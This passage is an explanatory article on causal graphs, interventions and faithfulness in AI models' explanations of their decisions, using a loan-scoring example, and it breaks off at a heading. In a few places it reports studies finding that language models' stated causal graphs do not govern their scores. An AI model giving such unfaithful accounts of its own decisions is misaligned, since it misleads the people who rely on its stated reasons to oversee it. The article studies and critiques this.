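# What causal claims mean in explanations of AI model behaviour: observation and intervention

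## Background: causal graphs, observation and intervention

A language model that helps with a decision can also produce an explanation of it, often in causal terms, stating which factors matter and which do not. For example, a lender might use a language model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, based on the application. When a loan officer asks how it arrives at the estimate, the model answers with a small graph. Income and debt each have an arrow into default, and default has an arrow into a collections letter, because the lender sends such letters to borrowers who have stopped paying. The weekday on which the application came in has no arrow to anything.

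A stated causal graph is a graph of variables and arrows that a model, or someone explaining it, offers as the account of a kind of decision. Whoever offers the graph is committed to claims about what would happen if someone paid off an applicant's debt or moved an application from Monday to Thursday. The graph can look like a summary of patterns in loan records, but such patterns may not imply anything about the effects of these changes. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have developed a precise language for this difference.

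### Variables, arrows and equations

A variable is anything that can take more than one value: income, the weekday, or default, which is 1 if the borrower stops repaying and 0 otherwise. An arrow represents direct causation, and the variable at its tail is a parent of the variable at its head. In the loan graph, income and debt are the parents of default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) requires that changing the parent still makes a difference to the child when all the other variables are held fixed at at least one combination of values. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the lender added missed payments to the graph, the arrow from debt to default might be replaced by a two-step path, with missed payments as the mediator.

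A path is a chain of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. On a directed path, the arrows all point the same way, as in debt → default → letter, where debt is an indirect cause of the letter. A common cause has a separate directed path to each of two other variables, as when a recession both cuts incomes and raises debts. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call an unmeasured cause latent in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Latent common causes are a standard reason why patterns in records mislead.

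The arrows alone do not show how much each parent matters, or even whether more debt makes default likelier or less likely. Structural equations fill that in. Each variable that has parents gets one equation, which computes its value from those parents and from an error term (ε) that stands for everything the graph omits:

Default = f(Income, Debt, ε₁)

Letter = g(Default, ε₂)

The weekday has no arrows, which means that it appears in neither equation. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations also have a direction. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines describe a device that adds two voltages, so that X₃ = X₁ + X₂. The rearranged equation X₂ = X₃ − X₁ is also true of the numbers, but X₃ does not cause X₂. A structural equation has the causes on the right and the effect on the left, and swapping them would change the causal claim.

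### The do-operator

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) models this as replacing the variable's own equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). On the graph, it removes all the arrows that point into X. A randomised trial does something similar physically, since a coin flip replaces whatever would normally decide who gets the treatment. The philosopher James Woodward has built a theory of explanation around interventions of this kind.

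The collections letter shows the operator at work. Nearly everyone who receives one has defaulted, so P(default | letter), the probability of default among people with a letter, is close to 1. Now suppose the lender posts a letter to every customer. The operation do(Letter = 1) cuts the arrow from default to the letter and leaves the equation for default alone, so the default rate stays where it was. The letter is excellent evidence of default and has no effect on it. (It also arrives too late for an honest forecast to use, which is a separate problem.)

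This reasoning assumes that the other equations stay the same under the intervention, a property called autonomy or modularity. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, warn that real systems do not always have this property, because giving patients a treatment may change their behaviour or how people measure the outcome. The assumption would also fail for the mass mailing if clerks began to record every customer with a letter on file as a defaulter.

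### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them.

An observational claim describes an association in what we observe, such as how often applicants with high debt default. It is written P(Y | X).

An interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes a variable, such as how likely an applicant is to default if the lender cancels their debt. This probability is written P(Y | do(X)), where X is the applicant's debt and Y is default.

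Counterfactuals are about a case that has already happened. For example, if a borrower had high debt and defaulted, would the same borrower have repaid with low debt? Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′), with the actual facts to the right of the bar and the imagined alternative to the left.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads does no better or worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But this particular coin came up tails, so the counterfactual result of calling tails is that the player would have won $10,000.

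The order of the levels matters because information from a lower level generally does not settle a question at a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every structural model, with exceptions that have probability zero under any smooth way of picking a model at random. More data of the same kind does not help. They add that the theorem still allows causal conclusions from records. An analyst who already has a causal graph can often combine it with records to work out the effect of an intervention, but the answer depends on the graph being right.

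Language models, like people, can confuse the levels. *RAudit* (2026), which presents a protocol for auditing their reasoning, reports cases in which models cited historical trends or correlations to support claims about what an intervention would do. It calls this error "rung collapse". The loan model would make the same error if it defended the arrow from debt to default only by citing the fact that indebted applicants default more often.

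### A harmless marker, worked through

Suppose that half of all applicants have a trait U that no lender records, say unstable work. Applicants with the trait default with probability 0.8, and applicants without it with probability 0.2. The application form also shows a marker Z, a prepaid phone number. By stipulation the phone has no effect on repayment. But unstable work leads people to choose prepaid phones, and the marker matches the trait 90% of the time: 90% of people with the trait have the marker, and 90% of people without the trait lack it. The graph is Z ← U → Y, where Y is default. For 1,000 applicants the expected numbers are these:

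| | Marker (Z = 1) | No marker (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Trait (U = 1) | 450 applicants, 360 default | 50 applicants, 40 default |
| No trait (U = 0) | 50 applicants, 10 default | 450 applicants, 90 default |
| Total | 500 applicants, 370 default | 500 applicants, 130 default |

The observational numbers come straight from the bottom row: 370 out of 500 is 0.74, and 130 out of 500 is 0.26. To get them from the probabilities, start with how much the marker reveals about the trait:

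P(U=1 | Z=1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

By the same step, P(U=1 | Z=0) = 0.1. Then average the two default rates with those weights:

P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74

P(Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

For the intervention, give every applicant a prepaid phone. The operation do(Z=1) cuts the arrow from U to Z. Half of the applicants still have unstable work, because a new phone does not change anyone's job:

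P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

Taking the phones away also gives a default rate of 0.5, because in the table the same 500 of the 1,000 people default whatever phones they carry. The marker therefore has zero effect, even though the records contain a gap of 48 percentage points.

Both calculations use the same default rates, 0.8 and 0.2, and differ only in how they weight them. The observational calculation uses P(U | Z), the mix of people who happen to have the marker, while the interventional one uses P(U), the mix in the whole population. A lender who sees a prepaid number learns something about the applicant's work, unless the lender handed out the phones. If U had no arrow into Z, the two sets of weights would be equal, and so would the answers.

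The counterfactual question is whether an applicant who had the marker and defaulted would still have defaulted without it. The equation for Y does not contain Z, and everything it does contain stays the same for this person, so the probability is 1. "The chance of default without the marker" is therefore 0.26, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the question is observational, interventional or counterfactual.

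The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through another case with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency causes both migraines and the eating of bananas. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days with a banana and 0.12 on days without, but it is 0.26 whether an intervention makes the person eat a banana or prevents it. An observed difference can even have the opposite sign to the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were. The drug helps only patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show.

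### The outcome and the score

So far Y has been the outcome, whether the borrower defaults. The language model's output is a different variable, the score S, with its own equation and parents. S depends on what the application contains and how the model processes it, and the borrower's conduct two years later does not affect S.

A change can affect the model's score S without affecting the outcome Y, and vice versa. Suppose the model has learned from records like those in the table, and its input includes the phone number but not the trait. If it fits the records well, it gives 0.74 to an applicant with the marker and 0.26 to one without. If we switch an applicant without the marker to a prepaid phone and put the new number on the form, the score rises by 0.48 but the chance of default stays the same. The marker is therefore a cause of S but not of Y. Losing a job a month after approval,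 on the other hand, makes a borrower more likely to default but doesn't change the score already on file.

This makes the loan model's answer ambiguous. The officer asked about the score, but the arrows in the graph point to default. The graph may well be right that the weekday has no effect on whether anyone repays, but the score could still differ between a Monday application and an otherwise identical one on Thursday.

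### Two meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" has two technical uses that are easy to confuse, since both turn up in discussions of causal graphs and models.

In research on AI explanations, faithfulness means that an explanation fits the model. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason in text before answering, credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with the usual definition: how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can look that process up directly, so other papers use something testable instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an observer predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs better with the explanation than without it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance. The interventions may alter the input,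 for instance by masking a word, or an internal variable that stands for a concept. The explanation must predict their effects to within the tolerance. Training must also have prepared the model for the altered states, so that the test does not measure its reaction to unfamiliar ones.

Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between what an explanation implies and how the model responds when someone changes the input. It concerns S, so if the loan model's explanation implies that phone numbers don't affect its scores, but changing the phone number moves a score by 0.48, the explanation is unfaithful even though phones have no effect on default.

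Faithfulness is an assumption used in causal discovery, the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. A causal graph entails certain independences. In the loan graph, for example, the weekday has no path to default, so the two should be independent. The Faithfulness Condition of Spirtes and colleagues adds the converse, that the data contain no independences, including conditional ones, beyond those the true graph entails.

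The Faithfulness Condition can fail when effects cancel. Suppose a higher income lowers the risk of default directly but also leads people to borrow more, which raises it. If the two effects cancelled exactly, income and default would be independent in the records, and an analyst who relied on the condition would leave out a real influence. For linear models, Spirtes and colleagues prove that the parameter values that produce such failures have measure zero, so an exact cancellation would be extremely unlikely. But Wang and colleagues point out that near-failures can take up a substantial share of the possible distributions, and in a finite sample a near-cancellation may be impossible to tell from an exact one. Whether the condition holds is a separate question from whether a model explains itself accurately, since a lender's records could satisfy the condition fully even if the model's account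 of its own scores were made up.

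## What arrows and missing arrows claim about a model

The loan model's graph has five variables, which make ten pairs, and only three pairs have an arrow. Most of what the graph claims comes from the seven pairs without one, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct effect between two variables, while drawing one may rule out very little.

### A missing arrow

*Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "irrelevant". X is informationally irrelevant to Y if learning X would not change our beliefs about Y once we know Z. X is causally irrelevant to Y if changing X while holding Z fixed would not change Y. A missing arrow in a causal graph is a claim of causal irrelevance.

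To state it exactly, write Y(x, z, w; u) for the value that Y would take in situation u if someone set X to x, Z to z and W to w. The situation u covers everything that the graph leaves out, as the error terms did in the loan equations. X is causally irrelevant to Y, given Z, if

Y(x, z, w; u) = Y(x′, z, w; u)

for every situation u, every pair of values x and x′, every z, and every setting w of any other variables in the graph.

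Each condition in this definition must hold in every case. If the weekday is irrelevant to the model's score, no applicant would get a different score on a different day, whatever their income, debt and other details. One pair of forms that differ only in the weekday and get different scores would refute this claim. Proving it by testing pairs is impractical because there are too many combinations of the other fields. If the form has twenty yes-or-no fields, the claim that any one field is irrelevant covers 524,288 settings of the other nineteen.

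Many language models sample their answers, so the same form may get 0.30 on one run and 0.33 on the next, which complicates the refutation. The definition rules out this variation by keeping u fixed, because u includes the model's random draws. An auditor who cannot fix those draws has to show that the gap between Monday and Thursday is larger than the gap between two Monday runs.

The setting w matters because some influences appear only when another variable is held fixed. Galles and Pearl give a small model in which W copies X, and Y depends on whether the two agree. Suppose the application form shows both a weekday and a date, and the loan model lowers the score of any form on which they conflict. Moving an application from Monday to Thursday changes both fields, so the score stays the same, but changing the weekday alone creates a conflict and lowers the score. The weekday is therefore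 relevant to the score under the strict definition, even though you couldn't see its effect in correctly completed applications.

Galles and Pearl also define a weaker, probabilistic version, in which X is irrelevant to Y if changing X leaves the probability of Y the same. The difference matters when comparing average scores. If a Thursday date raised half of the scores by 0.1 and lowered the other half by 0.1, the average would stay the same even though every applicant's score would change. The weaker version also supports fewer inferences. In one of their constructed models, changing either X or W alone shifts the probability of Y, but when both are set, the probability is one half whatever their values. An auditor who scrambled two fields at once and compared averages could therefore miss two real influences. The strict version rules this out, because two variables that are jointly irrelevant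 are also irrelevant one at a time.

### An arrow

On the weakest reading, an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The equation Default = f(Income, Debt, ε₁) allows default to depend on income, but it stays true even if f ignores income. No observation or experiment can refute an arrow read this way. If a model explained its score by drawing an arrow to it from every field on the form, the explanation couldn't be wrong, because it would rule nothing out.

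On the stronger reading, an arrow from X to Y means that X makes a difference to Y in at least one situation, with the other variables held at some setting. This is the background section's definition of a direct cause, which Galles and Pearl share. It reverses the burden of proof for a missing arrow, because one case in which the score responds to income confirms the arrow, while refuting it would mean trying every setting.

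The arrow from debt to default is correct even if debt matters to only one borrower in a thousand, and it doesn't show whether debt raises or lowers the risk. A loan officer who hears "the score depends on debt" will probably take it to mean more than that.

A chain of arrows supports an even weaker claim than a single arrow, because causal relevance is not transitive. Galles and Pearl show this with a threshold, and a lender's checklist can have the same form. Suppose a recent change of address adds one point, a missed payment adds two, and the score changes only if the total exceeds one. The address changes the total, and the total can change the score. But without a missed payment, the total never exceeds one, and with a missed payment, it exceeds one whether or not the address changed. The address therefore never changes the score, even though both arrows in address → total → score are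 correct.

Missing arrows are more dependable than arrows. Galles and Pearl prove that if every directed path from X to Y runs through Z, then X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z. If there is no directed path from X to Y, X is causally irrelevant to Y without qualification.

### Direct and total effects

The loan graph has no arrow from debt to the collections letter, although debt does affect the letter through default. The missing arrow means only that debt makes no further difference once default is held fixed. The weekday has no path to any other variable, so it affects none of them. When a model describes a variable as irrelevant, a listener can't always tell whether the variable has no effect at all or only no direct effect.

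Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines total and direct effects. The total effect of X on Y is how Y changes when someone changes X and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change that remains when the variables between X and Y are held fixed. In Pearl's example of a legal dispute over sex discrimination in hiring, the employer has to show that sex does not directly influence the decision, even if it has an indirect influence through qualifications. He quotes a 1996 opinion in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

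The same question arises for loans. Suppose women in the lender's area earn less than men, and the model's explanation includes the claim that sex is irrelevant to its score. If this claim is about the direct effect, a man and a woman with the same income and debt must get the same score. If it is about the total effect, women's scores must also be no worse than men's overall, which is probably false if the model uses income.

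There are two ways to stop the variables in between from responding. Let x₀ be the starting value of X, and Z the variable in between. The controlled direct effect sets Z to some chosen value z:

Y(x, z) − Y(x₀, z)

The natural direct effect instead keeps Z at whatever value it would have had under x₀:

Y(x, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. But the controlled direct effect with aspirin set to "yes" is not zero. A missing arrow requires a controlled direct effect of zero at every z, so the model needs an arrow from the drug to the outcome.

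Measuring the natural effect in patients is hard because it requires observing the same person under both conditions, which Pearl notes is rarely feasible. With a language model, an auditor can submit the same application twice, once under each condition.

### How cancelling paths hide an influence

An influence can be real and leave no trace in the correlations. The standard example comes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who in 1976 described a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) directly. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, writes the case as two equations, where X is the pill, M is pregnancy and Y is thrombosis:

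M = aX + U₁

Y = bM + cX + U₂

The direct effect is c, the indirect effect through pregnancy is ab, and the total effect is ab + c. If ab = −c, the total effect is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pill cuts the share of women who become pregnant from 50% to 10%, that pregnancy adds 10 cases of thrombosis per 1,000 women, and that the pill itself adds 4. Then ab = −0.4 × 10 = −4 and c = 4.

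| | No pill | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Share who become pregnant | 50% | 10% |
| Thrombosis per 1,000, not pregnant | 1 | 5 |
| Thrombosis per 1,000, pregnant | 11 | 15 |
| Thrombosis per 1,000, all women | 6 | 6 |

The pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated in the bottom row, yet the pill adds 4 cases per 1,000 among both pregnant and non-pregnant women. A trial that randomised only the pill would also find 6 cases per 1,000 both with and without it, because it measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, a researcher also has to hold pregnancy fixed.

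We may not be able to tell from records alone that anything has cancelled. The pill and thrombosis are independent overall but dependent once we know about pregnancy, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) explains that the graph pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis would produce exactly this pattern. An algorithm that assumed the Faithfulness Condition could return that graph, which has no arrow from the pill to thrombosis and an absurd one from thrombosis to pregnancy. We can sometimes detect a cancellation when there are more variables on the paths.

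The exact cancellation in Hesslow's case is a coincidence, and it disappears among women who would not become pregnant anyway, for whom the pill raises the rate from 1 to 5. Pearl prefers the direct effect for scientific explanation because it stays the same when marital status and other influences on pregnancy change. Galles and Pearl call an irrelevance stable if it would still hold after any change to the form of the equations that kept the same variables in each. An irrelevance that follows from a missing path is stable in this sense, but the zero in the bottom row is not.

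Some systems, however, routinely cancel influences. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) analyses a feedback system whose output depends directly on only one variable, the error. The output has zero correlation with the error but a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude with each of the three other variables. A lender can produce a similar effect by lending less to indebted applicants until everyone is equally likely to default. Debt and default would then be uncorrelated in the lender's records, though more debt would still raise the risk of default on a loan of any given size.

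### One drawing, two meanings

So far every arrow has been about interventions, but statisticians also use the same drawings to summarise records. A drawing whose arrows form no loops is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), the statistician Philip Dawid criticises drawing causal conclusions from the independences in observational data, which he thinks needs more explicit justification than it usually gets. He argues for cleanly separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions.

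The prepaid-phone example shows what can go wrong. Here Z is the phone, U is unstable work and Y is default. Consider three graphs:

Z ← U → Y

Z → U → Y

Z ← U ← Y

All three graphs fit the table of 1,000 applicants perfectly. As summaries of the records, they all mean that once we know about someone's work, knowing what phone they have doesn't help us predict default. They differ as claims about interventions. In the graph Z ← U → Y, giving everyone a prepaid phone leaves the default rate at 0.5. In the graph Z → U → Y, prepaid phones cause unstable work, so the same giveaway would raise the default rate to 0.74. Choosing between the graphs requires knowledge from outside the records, in this case that phones don't make people lose their jobs.

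One remedy is to include interventions in the graph. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys the different meanings a DAG can have and suggests that the cleanest version has extra nodes for interventions. In the phone example, this means adding a node F with an arrow into Z. When F is "idle", people choose their own phones; otherwise, F forces Z to a given value. The graph F → Z → Y then has a definite, testable meaning. Since F has no direct arrow into Y, the default rate among people with a prepaid phone must be the same whether they chose the phone or the lender gave it to them. The rates are actually 0.74 and 0.5, so this graph is wrong. The graph F → Z ← U → Y doesn't require the rates to be equal, and it fits both.

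In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) finds a related framework of Dawid's compatible in many respects with ordinary causal graphs. Whichever notation is better, the loan officer can't tell just by looking at the model's graph whether it summarises loan records or predicts the results of interventions, so someone has to say which.

### Which system the graph describes

An interventional graph still needs a stated subject. The loan model's graph could describe the world, the model's computation, or a rule for the model's decisions. Its arrows point to default, but the officer asked about the score.

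In *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026) argue that a meaningful explanation should target the world and reflect how the data came about. They criticise language models for fluent rationalisations that are unfaithful to that process. (Faithfulness here means faithfulness to the world, not either of the two technical senses in the background section.) Karimi (2026) likewise argues that the target of explainable AI is "reality itself". On this reading, the loan graph is about borrowers, and even a perfect account of the model's scores would not be the explanation sought if the model were wrong about who defaults.

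Other researchers want a graph of the computation. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) tries to recover a causal graph over a language model's "latent inference process" in tasks such as disease diagnosis and sentiment analysis. There is no true graph to compare with, so the paper checks whether each node's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. In all but one setting, the parents ranked among the three best sets in most test runs.

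Prediction is weak evidence for arrows, since an effect can predict its cause just as well as a cause can predict its effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper on interpretability research, argues that observing a model's internal components establishes associations between them and its behaviour, but that claims about the effect of changing a component need interventions on it.

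The third possibility is that the graph states a rule, which the model's later decisions either follow or break. The three readings give the same missing arrow, from the prepaid phone to default, three different meanings:

| Reading | What the missing arrow means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| World | Changing someone's phone does not change whether they repay | A trial in which handing out phones changes the default rate |
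| Computation | The phone number plays no part in the process that produces the score | An intervention inside the model that shows it does |
| Rule | Changing the phone number on the form must not change the score | Two forms that differ only in the phone number and get different scores |

The computation and rule readings can differ for Hesslow's reason, which is that effects along two paths can cancel. If the phone number raised the score through one internal path and lowered it equally through another on every form, the model's scores would fit the rule exactly even though its computation used the phone number.

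### The graph as a public causal contract

*Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, develops the rule reading. It starts from a situation like the officer's, in which a model offers a directed causal graph as the rationale for a kind of decision. The paper argues that we can treat the graph as a "public causal contract", relative to the variables in the task and the time of the decision. We need not take it as the true causal structure of the world or as a transparent diagram of hidden computation.

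In the contract, an arrow means that one variable may influence another, and a missing arrow is a claim that the first is irrelevant to the second. The contract also rules out information that arrives after the decision time, like the collections letter. The paper argues that a list of correlated inputs could not supply these terms, because it has no direction and excludes nothing. The model keeps the contract if the scores it later gives without being shown the graph respect the terms, apart from the ordinary variation between queries. An earlier form of the idea appears in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, where Jacovi and colleagues (2021) define a user's trust in a model as trust that some implicit or explicit contract will hold.

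A biased, incomplete or false graph may still be "behaviorally faithful", in the paper's words, if the model follows it. For example, a loan model's graph might have an arrow from nationality to default, and its scores might respond to nationality. The officer can then see the rule, object to it and perhaps get the lender to withdraw the model. If the graph omits that arrow but the scores still respond to nationality, the graph is what the paper calls an ornament. It looks better, but an officer who approves of it has approved of something that does not govern the scores.

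The paper puts faithfulness to the contract before questions of morality because, if a model's public reasons do not constrain its behaviour, people who debate those reasons are not debating what the model does. The paper says explicitly that keeping the contract does not certify fairness, legality or causal truth. In the audits it reports on admissions and loan tasks, models often broke the commitments in their own graphs.

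The argument for checking a model's behaviour before praising its reasons seems right, but the contract is weaker than the word suggests in two ways. First, it treats an arrow only as permission for a variable to influence the decision. A model that names debt as an influence and then ignores it entirely has not broken the contract, although its explanation would badly mislead the officer. Second, a model could keep any contract by permitting every influence. An auditor can fix these problems by reading each arrow as a claim that the variable affects the decision in at least some cases, and by giving no credit for a graph with no missing arrows.

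Comparing the graph to a promise is also imperfect because the loan model draws the graph in one conversation and scores applicants in another, where it has no access to the graph. A person who breaks a contract usually knows its terms, so when the model's scores depart from its graph, "inaccurate self-description" may be a better name for the fault than "broken promise". The name doesn't change the test or the officer's reason to care about the result.

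### From causes of default to causes of the score

The companion paper *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* has models report a task-level causal graph and then tests whether predictions stay stable when irrelevant details change. For the loan graph, the test relies on inferring "the score must not respond to the phone" from "the phone does not cause default", which is invalid as it stands. In the background calculation, a predictor that fits the records perfectly changes its score by 0.48 when someone edits the phone number, even though phones have no effect on default.

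It takes a further premise to make the argument work:

1. The phone does not cause default.
2. The score should respond only to causes of default.
3. Therefore the score should not respond to the phone.

The second line is a rule about how to forecast. No fact about borrowers implies it, and many good forecasters break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* has the classic example of a barometer, whose mercury drops shortly before a storm. The drop does not cause the storm, but a sailor would be wrong to ignore the barometer for that reason. Doctors likewise infer a disease from its symptoms, which do not cause it. These inferences work because, as Galles and Pearl explain, informational relevance is symmetric and causal relevance is not. Learning that the pavement is wet tells us something about whether the sprinkler was on, but pouring water on the pavement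 does nothing to the sprinkler.

The causes-only rule can lead to many more defaults. Suppose a lender has money for 500 loans and knows only which of the 1,000 applicants in the background table have a prepaid phone. If it lends to the 500 applicants without one, 130 of them default. Under the causes-only rule, it would have to ignore the phone and pick at random, and could expect 250 defaults.

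The causes-only rule reduces accuracy when the form leaves out important causes, as real application forms presumably do. If the form recorded unstable work, the best scores would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the phone would add nothing, because it predicts default only through what it reveals about work.

A model could therefore draw a correct graph of default, with no arrow from the phone, and still give the phone a large weight in its scores without contradiction. If the score changes when the form is edited, that doesn't show that the model treats phones as a cause of default either. The model has no information that an auditor changed the number, so it uses the new number as evidence about the applicant. If the form said that the lender had handed out the phones, a good forecaster would go back to 0.5.

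The contract view can be defended without the causes-only premise. On this view, the score should ignore the phone because the graph supplied with the model shows no influence from the phone, and the officer is entitled to rely on that graph whether or not phones cause default. The contract doesn't forbid the use of symptoms either. The graph can include the phone as a permitted influence, and the lender can then decide whether to accept that.

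This answers the objection only if the graph was about the score. If the officer asked what causes default and the model answered correctly, it made no commitment about its scores. An auditor who then finds that the score responds to the phone has found that the model uses a symptom, and it would be unfair to call that a broken commitment. The result of such an audit therefore depends on whether the prompt that produced the graph asked "what influences default?", which invites a description of the world, or "what will you allow to influence your score?", which invites a commitment about the score.

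The simplest precaution is to give the score its own node. For the phone example, with S as the score, the full graph has two branches:

U → Y

U → Z → S

The phone now has an arrow to the score and none to default, so an applicant who saw this graph would know that a new phone contract could improve their score without making them more likely to repay.

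## Evidence that predicts the outcome but is ruled out

A lender may decide to count a prepaid phone as evidence. Other evidence must have no effect on the score, even though it predicts default far better than a phone does. The collections letter is an extreme case.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Suppose that 10% of borrowers default, and that the lender sends a collections letter to 95% of those who default and, by mistake, to 1% of those who do not. Of 1,000 borrowers, 100 default and 95 of these get a letter. Of the 900 who repay, 9 get one. So

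P(default | letter) = 95 / (95 + 9) ≈ 0.91

P(default | no letter) = 5 / (5 + 891) ≈ 0.006

P(default | do(letter)) = 0.10

The letter does not exist yet when the lender decides on an application, but it can appear in the archive because each old file records everything that later happened to the loan. A predictor trained on those files could learn to use only the letter, and it would then be right about 986 of 1,000 old borrowers. New applicants have no letters, so it would give each of them a score of 0.006. The lender would expect about 6 defaults per 1,000 loans, but there would be 100.

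Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Deciding what is legitimate is hard. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A doctor would not have that information about a new patient, and a doctor who did have it would have nothing left to predict. The second objection does not depend on when the information becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging which inputs are legitimate takes knowledge of the field.

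Leakage of all kinds is common. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, counts 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Many of their errors are simpler than the one with the letter, such as testing a model on its own training data. In research on predicting civil wars, one study reached near-perfect accuracy using variables that were proxies for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in this and similar papers, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression, a method decades older. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, warns that illegitimate inputs are more likely to slip in when there are many inputs to check. This is a particular risk when a language model reads a whole loan file, because nobody has listed the details in the file one by one.

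The letter is ruled out because it was sent after the loan was approved. A letter about an earlier loan, already in the applicant's credit history, is ordinary evidence. The direction of causation doesn't matter, since a job loss after approval causes default and a forecast made at approval can't use that either.

| Evidence | Predicts default? | Causes default? | May it affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
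| Debt at application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letter about an earlier loan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Letter about this loan | Yes | No | No, it comes too late |
| Job loss after approval | Yes | Yes | No, it comes too late |
| Applicant's sex | Possibly | Possibly | No, where the law forbids it |

The last column does not follow from the other two. Inadmissible evidence may still correlate with default or even cause it, so a graph of default cannot show which evidence is inadmissible. Even in a graph of the score, a missing arrow could mean that the evidence is useless or that it is forbidden. The contract reading treats both cases alike, because the score must not respond to the evidence in either. But a loan officer who mistakes forbidden evidence for useless evidence will wrongly believe that it does not help predict which borrowers default.

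### Protected attributes and proxies

American anti-discrimination rules typically forbid action "because of" or "on account of" a trait such as race or sex, and Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, notes that this wording suggests a causal inquiry. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that leaving the trait out of a model's inputs is not enough to comply, because other inputs encode it indirectly and the model can still treat groups differently.

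Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use a causal graph to say which indirect influences of a protected attribute are acceptable. Someone has to choose a label for the variables that the attribute influences. A variable is called resolving if we accept the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. It is called a proxy if we think it should not affect the prediction, as might be the case for a name or the language spoken at home.

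The labels support two opposite defaults. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a skeptic viewpoint, in which every directed path from the attribute to the score is a problem unless a resolving variable lies on it, and a benevolent viewpoint, in which every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. A skeptic objects to the path sex → income → score until someone justifies income as a resolving variable, while a benevolent auditor accepts it until someone shows that income is a proxy.

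For a proxy P and a score S, their test of the benevolent rule is interventional. The score shows no proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′,

P(S | do(P = p)) = P(S | do(P = p′))

This condition can have an odd consequence. Suppose that employers discriminate against people with foreign-sounding names, which costs each of them $2,000 a year in income. The lender declares names a proxy, deletes them from the form and sets the score, here a measure of creditworthiness, to a constant w times income. The name still affects the score, because it affects income. To remove its whole influence, the lender has to add the money back:

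S = w × (Income + 2,000 × N)

where N is 1 for a foreign-sounding name and 0 otherwise. The name now has two paths to the score, and they cancel. So the formula has to use the name in order to stop the name from mattering. (The lender also needs the right figure. The income gap in its records would not do, because ethnicity may affect income by other routes as well.)

An auditor who edits only the name on the form will see this score change and may report a violation. Without the correction, the auditor would see no change, but people with foreign-sounding names would still get lower scores because of their names. The first rule forbids a direct effect and the second a total effect. In this example, no formula of this kind can satisfy both rules if it gives weight to income.

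### The Berkeley admissions

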